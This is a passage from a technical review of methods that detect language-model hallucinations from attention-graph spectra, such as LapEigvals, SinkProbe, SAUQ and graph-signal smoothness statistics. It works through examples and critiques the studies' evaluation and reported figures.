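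For each head, LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues and keeps the *k* largest. With *k* = 100, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B yield 102,400 numbers per answer. Principal component analysis compresses these into the 512 combinations that vary most across answers, and a logistic probe uses them to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. Sorting removes the information about which token produced each value.

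### How LapEigvals performed

Binkowski and colleagues tested the method on six question-answering datasets and three models. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Attention score, no training | Probe on log-determinants | Probe on eigenvalues of *A* | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
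| SQuADv2 | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.829 |

The eigenvalues of *A* are the attention weights each token gives itself, so the last two columns differ only in that LapEigvals also uses the attention each token receives. This raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06 on five of the datasets. The exception is TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions. Results for Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 were similar. The researchers tried five values of *k* and reported the best one without mentioning a separate validation set, so the figures may be slightly too high.

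Most of the signal is in the largest few eigenvalues. On TriviaQA, LapEigvals with *k* = 5 beat the probe on the eigenvalues of *A* with *k* = 100. The signal is also spread across the layers. For Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset, the best single layer gave an AUROC of 0.738 and all layers together gave 0.832. Rewording the prompt had little effect, with AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.895 for four prompts on Llama-3.1-8B.

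Changing the dataset mattered more. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.818 on NQ-Open, close to the 0.827 of a probe trained on NQ-Open itself. On CoQA, where the questions form conversations, it scored 0.702, against 0.830 for a probe trained there. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.522, barely above guessing and below the 0.616 of the probe on the eigenvalues of *A*.

### Attention sinks as the underlying signal

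A year later, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, gave these eigenvalues a simpler reading. The degree *d_i* is almost the same quantity as the sink score, a standard measure of how strongly a token acts as an attention sink. A LapEigvals eigenvalue is therefore a sink score minus self-attention. (Their printed formula for the sink score divides by *T* − *i*, which is 0 for the last token if positions start at 1. Counting the token itself, as LapEigvals does, avoids the problem.)

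Their own detector, SinkProbe, leaves out the subtraction. It sorts each head's sink scores and passes the *k* largest, uncompressed, to a logistic probe. In the three-token example the sink scores are 0.77, 0.30 and 0.10.

The subtraction matters most for the first token, which is usually the strongest sink. Suppose a head in a long text places 0.95 of every later token's attention on the first token. The sink score is then about 0.95, but the eigenvalue is about −0.05, because the first token's self-attention is 1. Another token that receives 0.02 on average and has a self-attention of 0.01 has an eigenvalue of +0.01, so it ranks above the first token. LapEigvals contains information about sinks, but the strongest sink doesn't stand out in its features as it does in SinkProbe's.

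Binkowski and colleagues compared SinkProbe with six other attention-based detectors on four models and seven datasets, two of which (GSM8K and UMWP) contain mathematical word problems. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the final number. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations, but usually by only about 0.01. With Mistral-Nemo, its lead over LapEigvals ranged from 0.007 on GSM8K to 0.029 on UMWP. Its largest loss was on UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B, where it scored 0.757 and a probe on log-determinants scored 0.809.

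The untrained attention score did better here than in the 2025 study, reaching 0.678 rather than 0.532 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different judges and sampling settings, and the later one doesn't explain why the scores differ. It also says *LLM-Check* found lower attention scores for hallucinations, which is the reverse of the rule *LLM-Check* used.

A version of SinkProbe that penalises non-zero coefficients kept 1% to 4% of the features, most of them from the middle and final layers. Performance rose sharply as *k* increased from 2 to 5. The strongest sink is almost always in the prompt and is typically the beginning-of-text token, while weaker sinks are more often in the answer, especially on GSM8K. Most of the top sinks are special tokens, spaces, punctuation or formatting, so the probe largely measures how much attention goes to tokens with little meaning.

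Sinks often have very short value vectors, so a sink that receives 90% of the attention can contribute almost nothing to the head's output. Binkowski and colleagues compared the size of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B. In the middle layers, the difference was largest where the probe relied most on sink scores, which suggests that the useful sinks are those with longer value vectors. This pattern didn't hold in some layers, and they don't claim that sinks cause hallucinations.

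The results also don't show that stronger sinks mean more errors. The probe's coefficients can be positive or negative, so a strong sink may raise the predicted risk of error in one head and lower it in another. The paper also argues that the attention score depends on sinks, but that link is looser, because attention to any earlier token, sink or not, leaves less for the diagonal.

### What remains of the bottleneck explanation

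Binkowski and colleagues proposed LapEigvals because they suspected that hallucinations come from a bottleneck in the flow of information between tokens, which a graph Laplacian can reveal. To support this, they tested whether the features differed between hallucinated and correct answers. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly in 91% of heads and the log-determinant in 80%. But they treated the ten eigenvalues from each answer as separate examples, so the Laplacian had ten times as many data points as the log-determinant. More data points tend to produce lower p-values even if the underlying difference is no larger.

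A more basic problem follows from the diagonal formula. Take two heads and a text of four tokens. In both heads, tokens 1 and 2 attend only to themselves, and tokens 3 and 4 each give themselves half of their attention. The heads differ only in where the other half goes:

| | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | (0.49, 0.01, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0) |
| Row 4 | (0.01, 0.49, 0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.5) |

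Head X has a bottleneck because tokens 1 and 3 exchange almost no attention with tokens 2 and 4, while head Y has no bottleneck. But the two heads have the same diagonal and column sums, so their LapEigvals eigenvalues, sink scores and attention scores are identical. Averaging each matrix with its transpose gives an undirected graph, which loses the direction of flow. The Fiedler value of this graph is 0.01 for X and 0.25 for Y.

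LapEigvals therefore can't measure a bottleneck inside a head. The eigenvalues might still be an indirect sign of bottlenecks if these tend to occur with certain patterns of sinks, but neither study tests this. SinkProbe's results also show that a detector doesn't need the Laplacian. The claim that the amount of attention a few tokens receive helps to predict errors is better supported. This doesn't mean that sinks are a fault, and some researchers argue that they are useful because they stop the model from mixing tokens too much.

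### A spectrum that depends on the whole matrix

*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) avoids the diagonal problem by using singular values, whose squares are the eigenvalues of *A*ᵀ*A*. This product is not triangular, so its eigenvalues depend on every weight in *A*.

They show that sinks distort this spectrum too. If all *n* tokens attend only to the first, *A*ᵀ*A* has one eigenvalue equal to *n* and the rest are 0. The large eigenvalue looks like strong transmission of information, but the head gives every token the same output.

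Their remedy is to weight each token by the attention it receives. They call the result the token difference operator, and with their choice of weights it simplifies to

$$D_{\mathrm{tok}} = C^{-1}A^{\top}A,$$

where *C* has the column sums of *A* on its diagonal. They describe the weighting as an intrinsic probability geometry. It defines a weighted way of measuring lengths in a flat space, so it involves no curvature.

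The largest eigenvalue is now always 1 and corresponds to giving every token the same value, which attention leaves unchanged because each row takes an average. The second-largest eigenvalue is the largest share of the variance between tokens that can remain after one pass through the head. For the three-token example, the eigenvalues are about 1, 0.17 and 0.07, so at most 17% of the variance remains. The second eigenvalue also differs between the two four-token heads, at 0.98 for X and 0.67 for Y.

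Viganò and colleagues summarise the spectrum with the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{n\,(\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2)},$$

which is 1/*n* if only one eigenvalue is non-zero and 1 if all of them are equal. The three-token example gives about 0.49. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio followed the diversity of the heads' outputs more closely than entropy or the log-determinant did, and it was less tied to sinks than most other measures.

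However, the entropy of the Laplacian's diagonal, which comes from LapEigvals, was the measure least tied to sinks. This fits poorly with the claim that LapEigvals works because of sinks. Viganò and colleagues suggest that the measure's link to sinks is weak because its degrees are normalised. Another possible reason is that subtracting self-attention nearly cancels a first-token sink.

### Using the spectrum to reject answers

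The same paper builds an uncertainty score called SAUQ. It picks one head in each of the middle third of the layers and computes that head's participation ratio *s_t* each time the model writes a token. It then updates a running confidence,

$$c_t = 0.2\,p_t + 0.8\,s_t\,c_{t-1},$$

where *p_t* is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. If that probability is 0.9, the ratio is 0.5 and the previous confidence was 0.8, the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. Each layer's uncertainty is 1 minus the average logarithm of its confidence, and SAUQ reports the highest value among the layers. SAUQ therefore combines attention with output probability, and it needs no labelled answers.

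The update rule comes from an earlier method, RAUQ, which uses attention to the previous token in place of *s_t*, so the two attention signals can be compared directly within the same rule. The evaluation uses the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average answer quality improves when a system discards the most uncertain answers. Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1.

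| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Qwen2.5-7B, questions | Qwen2.5-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUQ | 0.383 | 0.507 | 0.372 | 0.358 |
| RAUQ | 0.368 | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.332 |
| Same rule with Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.328 | 0.410 | not tested | not tested |
| Same rule with log-determinant | 0.328 | 0.417 | not tested | not tested |
| Entropy of output probabilities | 0.372 | 0.446 | 0.342 | 0.381 |
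| Best method that samples ten answers | 0.421 | 0.386 | 0.440 | 0.359 |

SAUQ's clearest success was on summaries with Llama, but it didn't carry over to Qwen, where plain output entropy did better. Length accounts for part of SAUQ's lead on Llama. When Viganò and colleagues compared Llama summaries of similar length, the lead over RAUQ fell from 0.093 to 0.046. Most of the remaining lead came from XSum, a set of news articles, where it grew with article length. The participation ratio contains a factor of 1/*n*, so it falls as a text grows unless the number of active directions grows with it.

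They also trained probes on the 16 largest eigenvalues of the token difference operator from each selected head of Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with LapEigvals. The new probes did better on TruthfulQA (0.845 against 0.810), worse on TriviaQA (0.873 against 0.892) and CoQA (0.824 against 0.852), and tied on GSM8K (both 0.866). The probes used only 16 eigenvalues because the operator's full spectrum takes a lot of computation, and using more might improve the results. So far, probes trained on a spectrum that depends on the whole matrix have not clearly outperformed probes trained on one that depends only on column averages and the diagonal.

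## Smoothness of token representations over the attention graph

Most of the detectors described so far use only attention weights. They give the same result for two texts with the same weights, even if the connected tokens have similar internal vectors in one text and unrelated vectors in the other. A series of papers by Noël combines attention weights with these vectors. Noël hypothesizes that tokens that attend strongly to each other have similar vectors when a model reasons correctly, and that errors disturb this similarity.

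The mathematics comes from graph signal processing, which extends frequency analysis from sound to networks. A low-frequency signal on a network has similar values at neighbouring nodes, just as a recording of a low note has similar air pressure at neighbouring moments. Here the nodes are tokens, the edges come from attention, and the signal is the tokens' hidden states, the vectors passed from one layer to the next.

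### Building the graph

The definitions below follow Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*. The method averages each attention matrix with its mirror image and then averages over the *H* heads of a layer. This gives one undirected graph per layer:

$$W = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{A_h + A_h^{\top}}{2}, \qquad L = D - W.$$

*D* has the row sums of *W* on its diagonal, and *L* is the graph Laplacian. If the three-token example were a layer's only head, the edges would be 0.3 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.35 between tokens 1 and 3, and 0.1 between tokens 2 and 3. Self-attention cancels, because it appears in both *D* and *W*. The Laplacian is

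$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & -0.30 & -0.35 \\ -0.30 & 0.40 & -0.10 \\ -0.35 & -0.10 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 0, 0.52 and 0.98. Unlike the eigenvalues in LapEigvals, these depend on every edge of the graph.

The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The next one, 0.52, is the Fiedler value, which is low when the graph has a bottleneck.

A high Fiedler value is harder to interpret. If every token in a long text attends only to the first, each edge has a weight of 0.5 and the Fiedler value is 0.5, which is almost the maximum for a causal model. The last token receives no attention from other tokens, so its edges add up to at most 0.5, which limits the Fiedler value of a text with *n* tokens to *n*/(2(*n* − 1)). A layer that consists entirely of an attention sink therefore looks about as well connected as possible, although the later tokens exchange no information with each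 other.

### Treating hidden states as signals

Suppose for now that each token's hidden state is a single number. The Dirichlet energy of a signal *x* is

$$E = x^{\top} L x = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2.$$

For the signal (1, 1, 0), the edge between tokens 1 and 2 contributes nothing because the two values are equal. The other edges contribute 0.35 and 0.1, so the energy is 0.45. The signal (0, 1, 1) is rougher, with an energy of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, because it changes across both of the strong edges. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so the formula uses the squared distance between the two tokens' vectors.

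Energy also grows with the size of the vectors. To remove this effect, Noël divides it by the largest energy that vectors of the same total size could have:

$$\text{smoothness} = 1 - \frac{E}{\lambda_N \lVert X \rVert^2},$$

where *λ_N* is the largest eigenvalue and ‖*X*‖² is the sum of all the squared entries of the hidden states. The two signals have a smoothness of 0.77 and 0.67.

The remaining two statistics split the signal into frequencies. Each eigenvector of *L*, called a mode, is a pattern over the tokens, and its eigenvalue is the energy of that pattern. In the example, the mode with eigenvalue 0 is constant. The mode with eigenvalue 0.52 is about (0.08, −0.74, 0.67), which mainly contrasts tokens 2 and 3, joined by a weak edge. The mode with eigenvalue 0.98 is about (0.81, −0.34, −0.47), which contrasts token 1 with the other two tokens, to which it has strong edges.

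Any signal is a sum of these modes. Let *p_m* be the share of the signal's squared size that lies in mode *m*. The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) and the spectral entropy (SE) are

$$\text{HFER} = \sum_{m > N/2} p_m, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_{m} p_m \ln p_m.$$

HFER is the share in the upper half of the frequencies. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the signal spreads over all of them.

| | Signal (1, 1, 0) | Signal (0, 1, 1) |
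|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Smoothness | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Shares in the three modes | 0.67, 0.22, 0.11 | 0.67, 0.00, 0.33 |
| HFER | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The statistics can rank the same signals differently. HFER doesn't distinguish the two signals, because with three tokens both upper modes count as high-frequency. The rougher signal has the lower entropy, since almost all of its variation falls in one mode. A rise in entropy therefore doesn't by itself mean that a signal is rougher.

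None of the formulas subtracts the average vector first, so a component that all tokens share makes any signal look smooth. Adding 10 to every value turns (1, 1, 0) into (11, 11, 10), which has the same energy but a smoothness of 0.999. A strong sink also raises smoothness, because it makes the largest eigenvalue grow with the length of the text. If 100 tokens all attend only to the first, their smoothness is about 0.98 even when their vectors have equal length and are unrelated.

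### Fabricated statements in small models

*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) first applied these statistics to DistilGPT-2, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, which have 6, 12 and 24 layers. The experiment compared factual statements with three types of fabricated ones, using three runs per model. On factual statements, energy rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell, which Noël calls an "energy mountain".

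The logical errors, such as "Two plus two equals seven" and "Shakespeare was born after he died", raised the final-layer HFER by 0.08 in every model, for example from 0.14 to 0.22 in GPT-2. Noël reports effect sizes of 1.05 to 1.20, measured as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference in means divided by the typical spread, with a correction for small samples. Statements with a substituted name or entity raised entropy by about 0.03, an effect size of 0.40 to 0.51. Semantic errors left most of the statistics close to their factual values. These effect sizes are very imprecise because there were only three runs per condition.

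The main trace of semantic errors was a higher Fiedler value, which Noël interprets as the model imposing too much coherence on a false statement. In newer models the change went the other way:

| Model | Factual | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.20 |

GPT-2 Medium also rose, to 0.83. Apart from the collapse in Qwen, the changes are small. The detector in the same paper flags a statement when its final-layer Fiedler value is unusually high. Because of the reversal, it would tend to flag the true statements on Phi-3, Llama or Qwen.

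The detector classified 71 of 80 test statements correctly (88.75%). Perplexity reached 75%, and a method that compares several sampled answers reached 65%. Since 50 of the statements were factual, labelling every statement factual would have scored 62.5%. Noël optimised the detector's threshold for each subject area, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of statements for doing so. With so few statements, this tuning could account for much of the lead over perplexity.

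The reported Fiedler values also don't fit the formula. For a ten-token sentence in a causal model, the limit given above is 0.56, and only two-token texts can have values of 0.76 or more. The code may have used a normalised Laplacian, which divides each edge by the degrees of its two tokens and allows higher values. If so, the results are still usable, but nobody could reproduce them from the published definition.

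### Valid and invalid proofs

*Geometry of Reason* (ICML 2026) is a much larger test. Noël used 454 formal proofs of problems from MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics written for the proof checker Lean. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models wrote the 300 invalid ones. Seven open models processed every proof. This is forced scoring, so the hidden states reflect how a model processes a supplied proof, not how it generates one.

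The differences were very large. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, was at least 2.09 in every model and reached 3.30. A value of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. For each model, Noël picked the statistic, the layer, the polarity and the threshold that worked best on labelled proofs. The paper reports accuracy in three ways, shown here for five of the models:

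| Model | Statistic with largest effect | *d* | Tuned on all proofs | Nested cross-validation | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER, layer 11 | 2.97 | 94.9% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER, layer 30 | 3.00 | 94.1% | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER, layer 26 | 2.43 | 89.9% | 85.0% | 80.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | smoothness, layer 25 | 3.30 | 93.4% | 84.8% | 75.8% |
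| Mistral-7B | smoothness, layer 26 | 2.09 | 85.9% | 83.9% | 73.6% |

The "tuned" figures use the same proofs to choose the settings and to measure accuracy. Nested cross-validation gives a fairer estimate because it repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the proofs, chooses the statistic, layer and threshold without them, and then measures accuracy on them. Noël attributes the gap between the two estimates to calibration and argues that it isn't overfitting, because the classifier has only one parameter. But five statistics in each of 32 layers give 160 candidates before any threshold is set, and picking the best one on the test data inflates the measured accuracy.

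The labels are a more serious problem. When the spectral method classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, Noël inspected the proof and often concluded that Lean had failed for a technical reason, such as a timeout or a missing import. The main results count these proofs as valid. Noël describes the method as tracking "Platonic validity", meaning logical coherence whether or not Lean accepts the proof.

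Some of the corrections are surely right, but the procedure favours the method. It checked labels only where the detector disagreed with Lean, and each correction turned one of the detector's errors into a success. The number of relabelled proofs also varies from 33 to 51 depending on which model processed them, although a proof's validity can't depend on that. In an audit of 51 relabelled proofs, two raters found that 14% were incomplete and included a statement by the model that it had failed. For Llama-3.1-8B, counting the 39 relabelled proofs as errors again would lower the tuned accuracy from 94.1% to about 85%.

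Authorship is another possible explanation. Even after the relabelling, people had written at least three quarters of the valid proofs, while models had written all of the invalid ones. One of Noël's two controls compared 16 valid and 16 invalid proofs that models had written, and found a significant difference only in the final layer's Fiedler value (*d* = 1.30). However, the valid group came from the relabelled proofs, which the spectral method itself had selected.

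In the other, more informative control, Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemma. This raised HFER in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.331 to 0.378, compared with a rise from 0.332 to 0.450 in the main comparison. Damaging the logic reproduced about 40% of the original gap. The rest could reflect authorship, or the models' invalid proofs may have been worse than the damaged ones.

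The effect also shrinks as proofs become more complex. For Llama-3.1-8B, *d* was 6.69 for single-step proofs and 1.31 for those with seven or more steps. When Llama-3.2-1B read informal solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, *d* was 0.78. The detector classified 77.1% of these solutions correctly, compared with 76.6% for always choosing the more common label. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, it classified 68.4% correctly.

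The strongest evidence for practical use comes from proof search. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 candidate proofs for each problem, and a ranking method picked one. A random choice succeeded on 22.4% of problems, the model's own log-probability on 29.8% and HFER on 34.2%. Combining HFER and log-probability raised this to 37.1%. One model wrote all the candidates, so differences between proof-writing models can't explain the gain. HFER was better than log-probability at picking one good proof, but log-probability was better at separating good proofs from bad ones overall (AUROC 0.979 against 0.962).

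### Polarity and impossible values

Noël's detailed results don't support the paper's claim that valid proofs have lower HFER and higher entropy, smoothness and Fiedler values in all the architectures. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs had lower entropy than invalid ones in layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) and higher entropy in layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). In Llama-3.1-8B, smoothness was lower for valid proofs in layers 8 to 13. Even in the experiment with damaged proofs, smoothness rose in layer 6 and fell in the last layer. HFER is the exception, since it was lower for valid proofs wherever the paper reports it among a model's strongest results.

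Many of the smoothness values are also impossible under the formula, which always gives a number between 0 and 1. Invalid proofs averaged 1.005 in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and −0.144 in layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini. The paper allows for negative values "in degenerate cases", but these would require the energy to exceed the maximum by which the formula divides it. As with the Fiedler values, the code seems to compute something different from the definition. When averaging heads, Noël weights each one by its total attention, which is the same for every head, so the result should match a plain average. But the paper reports different accuracies for the two methods, 94.1% and 93.6%.

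The proposed explanation for Mistral is also doubtful. Noël suggests that smoothness works best there because Mistral uses sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens. But proofs are typically under 1,000 tokens, according to the paper, so the window would rarely have restricted attention. Smoothness also worked best in Phi-3.5-mini, which has no such window. Training with a window might still have changed Mistral's attention, but results from one model aren't enough to establish this.

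### Wrong tool calls

In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël applied the same statistics to models that call external software. Three models each produced 1,000 calls on a public dataset, and 20% to 22% of the calls were wrong. Noël's main result was detecting 213 of 217 wrong calls (98.2%) from the smoothness of layer 26 in Llama-3.1-8B. Noël describes this as near-perfect detection and compares hallucination to a thermodynamic change of state.

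The false alarms give a different picture. Only 23.6% of the flagged calls were wrong. To catch 213 wrong calls at that precision, the rule must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, including roughly 690 of the 783 valid ones. Its AUROC was 0.541, close to guessing. In the table, the share of valid calls flagged follows from the other figures:

| Rule | Wrong calls caught | Precision | Valid calls flagged |
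|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every call (Llama) | 100% | 21.7% | 100% |
| Llama, smoothness of layer 26 | 98.2% | 23.6% | about 88% |
| Llama, five statistics | 97.7% | 34.0% | about 53% |
| Llama, two Fiedler values | 94.5% | 35.4% | about 48% |
| Mistral, five statistics | 82.1% | 60.5% | about 14% |

Noël makes this argument about perplexity in an appendix to the same paper. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, perplexity caught 99% to 100% of the wrong calls, but its precision only equaled the share of wrong calls in the data. Noël calls this recall "illusory" because the rule flagged everything. The layer-26 rule does only slightly better than flagging everything.

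The combined detectors are more useful. Five statistics together reached an AUROC of 0.900 on Mistral, 0.875 on Qwen and 0.845 on Llama. On calls about finance, where Llama was wrong 61.3% of the time, three statistics caught 86.1% of the errors with 81.0% precision. A stricter rule for Llama on general calls raised no false alarms but caught only 22 of the 217 errors. With four statistics in each of 32 layers, there are more than 260 million ways to choose five, so the choice needs testing on fresh data. Noël set thresholds on 50 to 100 held-out calls, but the reported counts cover all 1,000 calls, so it is unclear whether the results include the calls used to choose the statistics.

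Single statistics had a smaller advantage over simple confidence measures than the paper suggests. At its best layer, smoothness reached an AUROC of 0.804 on Mistral, against 0.79 for perplexity. On Qwen, smoothness reached 0.812 and perplexity 0.28. Noël presents this as a failure of perplexity, but the spectral rules use labelled data to choose whether high or low values indicate hallucination, and perplexity would score 0.72 if it could do the same. The AUROC of smoothness on Qwen also fell from 0.812 to 0.667 when Noël raised the sampling temperature, which makes output more random, from 0.3 to 1.5.

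### Using the whole spectrum

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, argues that a few statistics per layer waste most of the information in the eigenvalues. Khazem builds the same kind of graph and treats the Laplacian's eigenvalues as the energy levels of a physical system. This is a mathematical analogy and doesn't involve the temperature or energy use of the computer. The central quantity is the partition function,

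$$Z(\beta) = \sum_k e^{-\beta\lambda_k}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{-\beta\lambda_k}}{Z(\beta)}.$$

The parameter *β*, which physicists call inverse temperature, controls how much the larger eigenvalues contribute to *Z*. In the three-token example with *β* = 1, the eigenvalues 0, 0.52 and 0.98 contribute 1, 0.59 and 0.38, so *Z* is 1.97 and the shares *p_k* are 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. With *β* = 10, the eigenvalue 0 accounts for more than 99% of *Z*.

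Khazem computes three numbers from these shares. The free energy, −ln(*Z*)/*β*, is −0.68 at *β* = 1. The entropy of the shares is 1.02. The heat capacity, which is *β*² times the variance of the eigenvalues under these shares, is 0.15. Khazem's entropy depends only on the attention graph, while Noël's spectral entropy also depends on the hidden states, so the two are not comparable.

A fourth quantity, the spectral form factor, describes how the eigenvalues are spaced. Neighbouring eigenvalues of a large random matrix tend not to fall close together, whereas independent random numbers often do. A standard spacing ratio averages 0.536 for such eigenvalues and 0.386 for independent numbers. On question-and-answer pairs from the HaluEval benchmark, the ratio averaged 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones. Khazem interprets spacing like that of a random matrix as a sign that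 information mixes across the whole text.

With 20 values of *β* and 30 points of the form factor, each layer yields 90 numbers, or 2,880 for a model with 32 layers. A logistic probe on these numbers reached a mean AUROC of 0.763 over six models and six datasets. A probe on Noël's four statistics reached 0.739, and one on the ten largest eigenvalues per layer reached 0.698. The best results were on HaluEval (0.860) and the worst on the competition problems in MATH-500 (0.683). Another version uses no probe and measures how far the form factor is from that of a random matrix. It averaged 0.71, but its polarity reversed on the two mathematics datasets, where correct answers were further from the random pattern than wrong ones.

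The baseline with ten eigenvalues is weaker than the original LapEigvals, which keeps every head separate and uses up to 100 eigenvalues from each. The thermodynamic features' lead of 0.065 over this baseline therefore doesn't show that they would beat the original.

Khazem also tried adding hidden states, weighting each eigenvalue by how much of the signal lies along its eigenvector. On a subset of HaluEval with Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.798 to 0.811. The small gain suggests that the attention graph carries most of the usable information. However, the method as described projects the final token's hidden state onto the Laplacian's eigenvectors, which isn't possible unless the sequence happens to have 4,096 tokens. The hidden state has 4,096 entries, one for each dimension, while an eigenvector has one entry for each token. Khazem's version of Noël's statistics has the same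 problem.

Other figures in the paper conflict. An appendix gives the mean over all 36 combinations of model and dataset as 0.798, but the main results give 0.763. A probe trained on Llama-3-8B also averaged 0.84 on MATH-500 when Khazem applied it to five other models, while probes trained and tested on the same model averaged only 0.683. The models don't all have the same number of layers, so their feature lists differ in length, and the paper doesn't explain how one probe could take them all as input.

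### Grammar and complexity without errors

If these statistics track errors, they should stay fairly stable when a text changes in ways that don't affect its truth, such as from active to passive voice. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (Noël, 2025) provides a test of this, although it was designed to study grammar. It compared active and passive sentences in 20 languages, using at least ten paraphrases of each kind per language.

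In Phi-3-Mini, the English passive lowered the average Fiedler value in layers 2 to 5 by 0.446. The French passive lowered it by 0.134, and the passive in the other languages changed it by about 0.02 or less. Semantic errors changed the final-layer value in the same model by only 0.03. This comparison is loose because the layers differ, but it shows that phrasing alone can change the Fiedler value substantially. The shifts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B were much smaller.

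The way a tokenizer splits words may also matter. Across the 20 languages, the size of the shift correlated with the number of tokens per character at 0.51 in Qwen and −0.44 in Phi-3. Noël interprets these correlations as signatures of the two architectures. The rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme values, were only −0.11 and 0.18, so a few unusual languages probably produced most of the pattern. In Phi-3, English is an obvious candidate because it has a very large shift and few tokens per character.

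In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B long lists of three-digit numbers with no factual content. The lists ranged from a repeated constant to cycles of 2 to 64 values and chaotic sequences. Most came from the logistic map, the rule *x* → *rx*(1 − *x*), which produces either cycles or chaos depending on *r*. They compared 20 examples of each type at lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens.

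With enough context, the chaotic sequences had lower Fiedler values, higher HFER and higher spectral entropy than the constant and periodic ones. Among the periodic sequences, HFER rose with the length of the cycle. *Geometry of Reason* associates low connectivity and high HFER with invalid proofs, but here they appeared because the input was harder to predict. The statistics even separated types of sequence that the model predicted with about equally small errors. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the separation, so the model's response depended on their order as well as their variety.

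This offers another explanation for some of the detection results. If models make more mistakes on complex or unfamiliar text, a statistic that tracks complexity will predict mistakes even if the mistakes themselves don't affect it. The damaged proofs are some evidence that complexity isn't the whole explanation, since each began as a valid proof of the same problem. But deleting a step or inserting an irrelevant lemma also makes the text less predictable.

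Bao and colleagues also tested whether the graph was necessary. They replaced the Fiedler value with a measure of how concentrated each attention row is, and computed HFER and entropy using the order of the tokens in the text instead of attention. These simpler measures showed the same broad trends but separated the types of sequence less clearly. None of the error-detection studies by Noël or Khazem reports a comparable control, so it is unknown how much their detectors gain from combining hidden states with the attention graph.

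## Local curvature of the attention graph

A Fiedler value describes a whole layer with one number, so it can't show which connection in the graph is weak. Curvature gives each edge its own number, based only on the edges around it. Two studies from autumn 2026 apply curvature to attention graphs. Both build on the idea behind LapEigvals, that errors correlate with bottlenecks in information flow between tokens.

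### Paths that converge or spread

In smooth geometry, Ricci curvature describes how the distance between two travellers changes if they set off side by side in the same direction and keep going straight. Curvature is positive on a sphere, where their paths converge as meridians do towards the pole. It is zero on a plane, where the paths stay parallel, and negative on a saddle-shaped surface, where they spread apart.

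Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, explain how curvature carries over to graphs. They consider an edge and one further edge from each of its ends. If the two further edges meet at a shared neighbour, they form a triangle with the first edge, which corresponds to positive curvature. In a square grid they run in parallel, which corresponds to zero curvature. In a tree they branch apart and never meet, which corresponds to negative curvature. This discrete curvature depends on the attention weights a model produces, unlike the fixed curvature of the sphere of probabilities, so it could differ between right and wrong answers.

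Researchers mostly use one of two definitions. Ollivier curvature spreads one unit of weight over the neighbours of each end and measures how hard it is to turn one distribution into the other. In the form that He, Anand and colleagues (2025) give in *HELM*, a paper on language models built in curved space, it is

$$\kappa(i,j) = 1 - \frac{W_1(\mu_i,\mu_j)}{d(i,j)},$$

where *μ_i* and *μ_j* are the two distributions, *W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance between them and *d* is the distance between the two nodes.

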